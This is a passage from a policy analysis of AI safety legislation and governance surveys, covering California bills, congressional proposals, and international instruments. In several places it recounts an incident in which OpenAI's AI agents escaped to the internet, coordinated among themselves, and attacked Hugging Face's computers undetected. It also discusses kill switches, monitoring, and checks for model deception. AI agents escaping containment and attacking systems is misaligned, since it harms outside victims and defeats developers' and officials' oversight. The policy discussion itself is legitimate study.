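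A licensing office would also make mistakes. Suppose two of every 100 new models are dangerous, and the office's tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also reject 10% of safe ones. On average, it would reject 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so about 84% of its rejections would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong rejection costs $1 billion in delay, and a dangerous model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the office prevents $18 billion of expected harm at a cost of $9.8 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents only $1.8 billion of expected harm at the same cost. Much of the disagreement about licensing is over this probability, which nobody can measure.

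### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties without requiring a license. The first version would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power for training and created a state body to oversee frontier models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

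Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

Newsom argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the compute threshold, and OpenAI's o1-mini had illustrated the problem a few weeks earlier. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. That objection makes sense for harms that depend on how a model is deployed, but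 the virus model is dangerous in any setting.

SB 53 then dropped the main safety duties. According to a 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The committee wanted developers only to disclose whether they could.

### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. They were unusual in a session whose AI bills mostly addressed everyday harms. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also describes bills on chatbots, advertising, health care and employers' use of software to fire workers.

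Under SB 813, the state will approve "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to examine AI systems for safety risks and recommend repairs. Developers can decide whether to use one. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the main incentive is that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues over harm from the AI system. A court could count the audit in the developer's favor and still hold the developer responsible. An earlier version of the bill would have rewarded companies far more, with what the California Senate Judiciary Committee called an "immunity shield".

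The weaker reward is safer for the public than full immunity, under which a developer could have chosen the most lenient approved auditor and stopped worrying about lawsuits. But a careless company now has little reason to volunteer. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a stricter system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Companies would have to hire a private regulator that the government has licensed and can close down. SB 813 creates something like these private regulators but doesn't require companies to hire one.

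AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register and meet standards of independence and reporting. It could therefore improve audits of hiring software as well as of frontier models. Moses gives 2029 as the starting date. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) appears to bring part of this work forward to December 1, 2027, and sets a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the criteria under SB 813.

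### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom issued that order on September 18, after the summer's escapes. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) contrasts the order with his veto two years earlier. The order also refers to "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons", without giving details. Newsom asked the state's Government Operations Agency whether California should place auditors inside laboratories, require independent checks of developers' safety documents, require a tested "kill switch", and count more losses of control as reportable incidents.

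The agency answered on November 18 in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield, a co-author of Anderljung's paper. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

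State standards would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which requires companies to keep their promises but lets them choose what those promises are. Such standards are hard to write because nobody can measure the danger well. The state could begin with precautions that an inspector can check, such as isolating test environments from the internet or keeping records that agents cannot alter. Either precaution would have helped in July, though meeting these standards would not prove a model safe.

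The governor's summary applies the standards to "all AI companies", which addresses his earlier objection that SB 1047 ignored small developers. But that scope is too broad, because a standard for isolating dangerous agents makes no sense for a company that sells photo filters. The legislators who turned the recommendations into bills limited the bills to frontier developers.

### OpenAI's request and the advantage to incumbents

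In an August 2026 LinkedIn post, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers, during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), doubted that competitors could absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays" and use a meaningful amount of computing power.

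Kimura's point applies to any cost that does not grow with company size. If secure testing costs $20 million a year, a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends 0.2% of it on testing, while one with a $100 million budget spends 20%. Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small developers or having the state pay for evaluations, but they cannot remove it entirely, because a small company's AI agents can also break into a hospital's computers.

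A company's motives are also weak evidence of whether its proposal is good. OpenAI benefits if its rivals must buy safeguards it already has, but so do the organizations those rivals' agents might otherwise attack. Self-interest is easier to detect in what a company leaves out. The account of OpenAI's request mentions monitoring and cybersecurity, which the company was already improving, but no state power to shut down its models.

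### AB 1 and evaluators inside the laboratory

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. It would strengthen SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the main changes:

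- Developers would assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.
- Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large frontier developers.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The definition of such incidents would include losses of control like those of summer 2026.
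- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

The new definition could matter more than the shorter deadline. If AB 1 had been in force and had covered the agents' first escape to the internet in May, California would have known about the escape more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the bill required a report only after a break-in at another company, the state would have heard on about July 21, when OpenAI told the public.

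Embedded evaluators would let the state verify what developers report about risk. SB 53 lets the state read a summary but not check it, and Moses argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats. To assess threats more accurately, evaluators would need access to test records, monitoring alerts and the models that only staff use. The state would assign them, so unlike New York's hiring auditors, they would not depend on the developer for their next contract.

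Evaluators who sit beside the same engineers every day may start to share their assumptions. The US nuclear regulator faces this problem with its resident inspectors, so it limits how long each can stay at one site. California could do the same, but it would need enough qualified people to rotate. Placing six evaluators in each of five laboratories would take 30 specialists, compared with the 38 on the EU's new team. The evaluators would also learn valuable secrets, so the state would have to protect that information and restrict which AI companies they could join afterward.

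### A lower compute threshold

AB 1 would lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also change the test for a large developer from revenue above $500 million to spending above $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A start-up with billions from investors but no product would then have the full set of duties.

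The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to a threshold of 10^25 operations in a separate draft bill in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that the threshold would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier. The cost of reaching it gives his view some support. Nvidia's H200 chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need about 3.5 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $10.5 million, which many start-ups can afford.

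AB 1 partly addresses his concern, because its strictest duties depend on spending. But a lower threshold would still miss dangerous models that needed less training. Legislators could let the state extend the rules to a model that tests show has dangerous abilities, as the European Commission can. But someone would first have to test models below the threshold, and their developers would have no duty to submit them.

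### How SB 27 would slow AI research

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses the danger of AI systems doing most of the research on their successors, which existing laws barely restrict. A model could then become much more capable in the months between two of SB 53's quarterly summaries. Becker says the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but he doesn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

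Those companies would publish a monthly report showing how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify it. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the Office of Emergency Services could then cap the computing power used to build more capable systems, delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risks. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that the Office would review any cap or delay every quarter. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing limits on how fast, or even how far, capabilities advance.

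Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 500,000 for customers, 450,000 for research and 50,000 for reducing risks. The Office then sets a maximum of 30% for research and a minimum of 10% for reducing risks. The company would have to move 150,000 chips out of research and use at least 50,000 of them for reducing risks. It could use the rest to serve customers.

A cap on the share might not slow research for long. If the company doubled its total to two million chips, it could use 600,000 for research, a third more than before the cap. If better methods doubled what researchers got from each chip every year, that would make up for the cut from 450,000 to 300,000 chips in about seven months. The Office would have to keep tightening the limit or set an absolute one. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known online as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps on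 a share of computing power.

A simpler proposal is to make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. A developer that finished a new model every 90 days and had to wait 30 days to use it would work with the older model a third of the time. Evaluators could use the wait to look for signs of deception before the model helped build its successor. The law would need to define when a model counts as new, because developers could otherwise easily evade the rule by calling a slightly changed model an update.

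Verifying the monthly reports would be difficult. Purchase records and electricity use can show roughly how many chips a company runs, but not what it uses them for. An agent that writes code for a customer and one that writes code for the next model can look identical from outside. Some work also belongs in two categories. For example, a better method for detecting a model's mistakes reduces risk, but it can also help train a more capable model. Evaluators would need samples of the computing jobs and consistent rules for classifying them.

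The most serious objection is that SB 27 would slow five companies while competitors elsewhere continued. It would also delay useful products. Supporters reply that companies neglect precautions they know about because of competition. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says companies "are not willing to risk falling behind". If all five slow down together, none loses ground to the others. This is a good argument about the five companies but a weak one about a Chinese developer, unless export controls or an international agreement also hold that developer back.

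Two other Senate bills from the same day, SB 11 and SB 13, take different approaches. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Mowshowitz identifies SB 11 as the moratorium and believes SB 13 would build on AB 1.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

California currently cannot order a company to shut down a dangerous model without going to court. The proposals in the November report and AB 1 would let it do so. Such an order would work best for a model on the developer's own servers, including one that only its staff use. It would not affect weights that thieves had already copied.

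A shutdown also depends on someone noticing the danger. A kill switch would not have helped in the week after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible. Evaluators would have to test the monitoring together with the switch, for instance by releasing a harmless agent and timing how long the company takes to find and stop every copy.

A mistaken shutdown order could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, and a hostile official could use an order to punish a company. The second risk is real, since a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. Legislators can reduce both risks by limiting orders to a few days unless a court extends them, and by letting officials stop a developer's internal AI agents without stopping service to customers. SB 1047 would have required developers to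 consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### A ban or a board in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that they define it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

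The definition is the bill's weakest part. Current models surpass nearly everyone at some intellectual work, including proving theorems, but fail at other tasks that people find easy. A prosecutor could therefore argue that they exceed human cognitive ability, and a developer could argue that they don't. Courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids. No one has a safe way to test whether a model could disempower humanity, either. Supporters, who include some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can answer that a badly placed limit is better than none when the mistake could be permanent. That argument supports a pause more strongly than it supports prison sentences for violating an unclear limit.

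Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner propose a federal safety board instead of a ban. A board can judge one system at a time and correct its rules as it gets new evidence, so it does not need to define superintelligence in advance. But it can approve a dangerous system by mistake. It would reduce catastrophic risk only if it could obtain evidence from developers and act on it.

Cappelletti thinks the ban is unlikely to pass, since Congress has struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Like the other pending federal bills, both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

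### Relocation and the Constitution

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Moving does little to avoid rules about products, because a company in Texas must still follow California law when it sells in California. SB 27 would regulate research that a company may never sell, so moving the research to another state could put it outside California's jurisdiction. The state's main advantage is that 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California. Moving thousands of specialists would be slow and expensive, though a company could start by opening its next laboratory elsewhere.

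The US Constitution also restricts how a state can regulate business beyond its borders. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. That ruling helps a state that sets conditions for selling an AI model. It offers less support for a state that limits how a company uses chips in a Texas data center, especially if the company's researchers also work in Texas.

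Developers could also object that a law violates their freedom of speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and other categories of content. A requirement to report chip counts each month would be easier to defend, because a count is more factual than a company's opinions about controversial speech. Requiring approval before a developer publishes a model's weights would carry more legal risk, because some courts have treated computer code as speech.

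Embedded evaluators raise a different problem because they could violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a business must usually have a chance to challenge an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. The Court has recognized exceptions for very few heavily regulated industries, and frontier AI is not yet one of them. AB 1 would be safer from legal challenge if it included a quick procedure for resolving disputes over access and a similar review soon after any emergency order.

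Even if the bills survive these challenges, they may take effect late. Legislators begin work in earnest on January 4, 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But a California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally wait until January 2028. Moses notes that a bill usually needs a two-thirds vote as an urgent measure to take effect sooner.

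## Coverage compared across instruments, risks and countries

Three surveys from 2026 compare AI policies. Two measure how much attention policies give to each risk, and the third compares the duties in nine sets of rules for frontier developers.

### How MIT and CSET classified 1,000 documents

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's CSET carried out the largest survey. They used AGORA, CSET's archive of mostly American AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. Checking 1,000 documents for 24 types of risk takes 24,000 judgments, so they used a language model. CSET reports that they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They first applied it to more than 950 documents, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an extension to more than 1,000.

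Claude scored each document on each risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. A score of 3, or "good coverage", requires clear procedures for dealing with the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. A bill that only named biological weapons as a danger of AI would get a 2. If it also specified how and when an agency must test whether models can help with such weapons, it could get a 3.

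The comparison with human reviewers covered only six documents, so it may be weak evidence of how well Claude recognizes the rarer risks. For example, about 6% of US federal documents mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. If the researchers had drawn six federal documents at random, there would have been a 71% chance that none mentioned it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that Claude is too quick to count a document as covering a risk if it contains governance language. The researchers do spot checks, but the initiative says a systematic validation is still under way.

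### The most and least covered risks

Across the whole archive, the most covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the language model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for its high rank to be reliable.

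The most useful figures on catastrophic risk come from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They analyzed the 684 US federal documents in the archive that were last active between January 2020 and January 20, 2026:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
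| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |

Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, so US officials have not ignored catastrophic risk, but they have paid little attention to loss of control. The closest category, AI pursuing its own goals, has good coverage in only 10 of 684 documents (1.5%), and interactions between agents have good coverage in one. Less than six months after the survey's cutoff, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages, and many of them were attacking Hugging Face together.

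### What the counts leave out

Many of the documents never became law. Claude classified most of the archive as "hard law", which includes bills that would be binding if they passed. Of these documents, 43% had been enacted and 46% were defunct, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. If the same share of the 40 federal documents with good coverage of dangerous capabilities had been enacted, only about 17 would be in force.

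The enacted laws are also an unusual group. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that most came from the annual defense bills and concern national security. A provision requiring the Pentagon to study AI-enabled weapons may get a high score without restricting any private developer.

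Hung and colleagues give every document equal weight, so a research program for flood forecasters counts as much as an executive order on frontier models. A document can also describe a danger in detail without requiring anyone to act on it, and good coverage does not show that the measures work.

AGORA excludes general laws, such as those on securities, civil rights and liability for damage, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. California sued OpenAI under two such laws. The exclusion matters even more for everyday harms. Experts rated finance as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, but only 20% of the federal documents that mention such fraud also mention finance. Older fraud laws still protect banks, because they apply whether or not the criminal used AI.

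### Scoring 21 instruments

A forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), also considers enforcement. Franklin scored 21 instruments against 29 risks. The instruments included the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, international declarations and companies' own safety policies. An instrument got 0 for a risk it did not mention, 1 for a mention without practical provisions, 2 for specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licenses or an oversight body supported those requirements or practices.

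The average score was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight areas. In 58% of the combinations of instrument and area, the instrument did not address the area, and in another 30% it only mentioned the area. Enforceable provisions appeared in 2%. Alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

The average makes narrow laws look worse than they are. New York City's hiring law could score 3 for discrimination and 0 for the other 28 risks, averaging about 0.1, even though a law against biased hiring doesn't need to cover risks such as biological weapons. The 2% figure is more informative, but it also depends on one person's judgments and on which instruments Franklin chose.

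The companies' policies scored higher than the EU AI Act on the most severe risks. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on both alignment and security, while the Act scored 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security. The Act leaves most of the detail on weapons and cyberattacks to the Code of Practice, which may partly explain its low score. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development, and is unlikely to write binding rules against its own market power. Franklin argues that strong company policies on technical safety can create a false impression that someone is dealing with the other risks too.

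### Agreement on four measures

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for frontier AI: six laws and bills from US states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models.

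This agreement is weaker evidence for the four measures than nine independent conclusions would be, because many of the same people took part. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote California's expert report and vice-chaired a group that drafted part of the EU's Code. The same few companies also lobbied in each place. CSIS found that state bills became law when they resembled existing industry practice, and that stricter bills failed.

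The stricter provisions would have changed what developers could do with a dangerous model. An early version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban. Legislators also removed requirements for outside evaluation from both the RAISE Act and California's SB 53. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined included SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

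Existing industry practice is a poor standard to copy. CSIS cites ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for risk management maturity. A law requiring every developer to publish and follow a safety framework could raise the worst companies to the level of the others, but that level may still be too low.

### The instruments against five risks

The next table covers the instruments in force, including those whose main duties have not started. It does not include bills that have not passed. The marks have these meanings:

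- **Binding result**: someone must meet a requirement about how a system behaves or how much risk it poses, and an authority or court can enforce it.
- **Duty to report**: someone must disclose information but can comply without making the system safer.
- **Indirect help**: the instrument could reduce the risk through voluntary cooperation, as a side effect, or through fear of a lawsuit.
- **Nothing**: the instrument has no significant effect on the risk.

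| Instrument | Deployment harms | Weapons assistance | Large cyberattacks | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: rules for uses | Binding result | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act: rules for models | Indirect help | Binding result | Binding result | Binding result | Duty to report |
| New York City's hiring law | Duty to report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
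| SB 53 and the laws modelled on it | Nothing | Duty to report | Duty to report | Duty to report | Indirect help |
| Lawsuits and product liability | Binding result | Indirect help | Indirect help | Indirect help | Nothing |
| US federal purchasing rules | Binding result | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| US chip export controls | Nothing | Indirect help | Indirect help | Indirect help | Indirect help |
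| US and UK testing institutes, and standards | Indirect help | Indirect help | Indirect help | Indirect help | Indirect help |
| China's model registration | Binding result | Indirect help | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Four of the nine instruments require a result for deployment harms. Only the EU's rules for models require one for weapons assistance, large cyberattacks and loss of control. No instrument requires one for recursive self-improvement.

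### Disputable marks

The three "binding" marks for the EU's rules for models are the most important marks and among the easiest to challenge. Because developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, a critic could say the rules amount to little more than a duty to report. The marks depend on the Commission's power to reject those limits and restrict a model. So far, the Commission is known to have used its new powers mainly to ask for information. If it never goes further, "duty to report" will be the more accurate mark.

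SB 53 could get a higher mark where large developers have specific safety frameworks, because they must keep the promises they make. The table uses the lower mark because the law also allows vague promises. The law addresses recursive self-improvement only indirectly. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use might reveal the danger, but they do not have to describe how a company uses AI in its research.

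No court has yet required a developer to contain its agents. If California wins the order it wants against OpenAI, a lawsuit would legally bind at least one company to address loss of control. The order could also reduce the risk of cyberattacks by escaped agents.

The table rates China's registration system below "binding" for weapons assistance because the system's tests check a model's answers and not its abilities. A binding rating might still be justified, since the system requires services to refuse dangerous questions.

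Purchasing rules have a small effect on weapons assistance through their testing duties for federal laboratories. The table omits it because almost everyone who might misuse a model is outside the government. The mark for deployment harms is generous, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

Export controls on chips could increase some risks if they made US developers hurry. The table gives them credit because they may delay foreign developers. Export law can also restrict access to a model directly. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The order was binding, but it restricted access by citizenship and did not address the models' safety, so an American criminal could have kept access.

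### The EU, the United States and China

The EU has the widest coverage. Its rules on how AI is used address discrimination and manipulation, and its rules for models address mass-casualty risks. However, the duties for high-risk systems start late, the AI Office has a small staff, and the EU has little power over research that never leads to a product in Europe.

In the US, New York City and Colorado regulate employers and other users of AI, while California, New York State and Illinois regulate frontier developers. The two kinds of law hardly overlap, so a state can be strict about chatbots and have no rules for frontier models. According to CSIS, state laws on frontier AI cover a narrower set of harms than the EU's rules, which extend to violations of fundamental rights and environmental harm.

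The US federal government has no general law on either kind of risk. It has detailed purchasing rules for everyday harms and voluntary tests for catastrophic ones. In an emergency, officials rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control and military procurement. These laws can be powerful, as the June order showed. But they also let officials act for reasons unrelated to safety, as a federal judge found in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

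China requires measurable results before a model's public release, and neither the EU nor any US state requires this for frontier models. But the results concern what a chatbot says, and the rules exempt models that companies use only internally.

If a California company trains the virus model and uses it only for its own research there, Chinese registration and US purchasing rules do not apply, and the EU's rules might not. Of these policies, only SB 53 clearly requires the company to tell officials about the danger.

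### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has one of the most capable AI testing institutes but no law on frontier models. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Earlier that year, Peter Kyle, later technology secretary, proposed a legal duty for companies to share test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The legislative program the government announced in May 2026 still included no AI bill, as Jones (2026) reports in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

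The escapes of summer 2026 changed the government's position. In October, it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). These powers go well beyond the reporting duties the Cabinet Office had described that month. If the government assigned them to the AI Security Institute, its testers would no longer depend entirely on developers' goodwill. Enforcing an inspection of a laboratory in San Francisco would still be difficult without American cooperation.

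*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law. They include statutory access to models, controls on internal use, mandatory incident reports, a power to stop a system and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The EU at least partly addresses most of these, while a developer in Britain could respond to each with a voluntary promise.

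South Korea has gone further by combining rules for AI uses with rules for very large models in its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users about generative AI and label some of its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and loans, must manage risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. The government set the compute threshold for additional safety duties at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. If a system exceeds that threshold and meets further conditions, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

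That result is formally binding for large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about half a minute. The ministry's power to investigate and order corrections is therefore a more serious threat than the fine.

Japan chose to promote AI rather than restrict it. Its AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan. The government can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and offer guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no penalties or special duties for frontier models. In the table, it would get "indirect help" for deployment harms and little credit for the other four risks. Ordinary Japanese laws on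 privacy, crime and compensation still apply.

### Models that only staff use

The instruments cover recursive self-improvement weakly because they mostly apply when a model is sold or released to the public. A developer can use one model to build the next, and that one to build another, without selling or releasing any of them.

The main exceptions are SB 53's summaries of internal risk and the lighter tests that signatories to the EU's Code run during training. But a quarterly summary could describe a model the company has already replaced.

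The risk of losing control is also hard for outsiders to see when developers use their AI systems internally. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its computers and told the public, but if OpenAI's agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no outside victim to report it. None of the instruments in the table provides for a permanent government inspector inside a developer.

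### Published weights and small developers

Most of the instruments depend on someone being able to correct a model after release, which is impossible once other people have downloaded its weights. The decision to publish the weights is therefore the last chance to prevent misuse, but none of the instruments requires an official to approve it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about adding such a requirement. Openly released models let independent researchers study safety and let small companies compete, and most pose no catastrophic risk. A narrower rule could apply only to models that give serious help with weapons in tests. Those tests would have to be reliable, because officials could not reverse a mistaken approval.

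Coverage also differs because the EU sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations and California sets its at 10^26. According to CSIS, estimates by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as California's. The true figures are probably higher, because developers seldom reveal how much compute they used.

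New York legislators tried to cover smaller models and gave up. An earlier version of the RAISE Act applied to models that cost as little as $5 million if their developers had built them by distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed lawmakers, but the provision would have missed any efficient model built another way, and New York removed it. The EU can designate individual models regardless of how they were built.

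### Powers to stop a developer

Existing powers to stop a model mostly apply to its sale or use. None of the instruments in the table lets an official order a domestic developer to interrupt a training run because the model is becoming too dangerous. A judge could issue such an order in a lawsuit, but probably not in time.

Developers therefore make most of these decisions themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organizations because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that a company with different priorities might have released the model. The Commission has since gained the power to keep such a model off the EU market.

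### When prevention fails

Even a government with all these powers would sometimes act too late. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Franklin likewise found almost no provisions for coordinating in a crisis. Officials learn of incidents through the reports in SB 53 and the EU's Code, but these reports do not settle who should do what next.

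If thieves stole the virus model, the developer might expect the government to warn hospitals and DNA suppliers, while the government expected the developer to do it. Cloud companies might be able to find and shut down stolen copies but not know what to look for. The most urgent work could go undone even if each organization had a sensible plan.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their planned responses to specified scenarios. Officials could then find duplicated work and missing tasks before an emergency. A company might promise more than it would do, and Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Some plans would also help attackers, so access to those plans would have to be restricted.

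Such a registry would be cheaper than licensing and would not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. It would also help after a large cyberattack by people without access to a frontier model. But companies have little reason to pay for preparations that mostly benefit others, so governments would probably have to require or fund them. Rapid-response plans could limit an epidemic or a cyberattack, but they would be much less useful against an AI system that could hide from the people trying to stop it.
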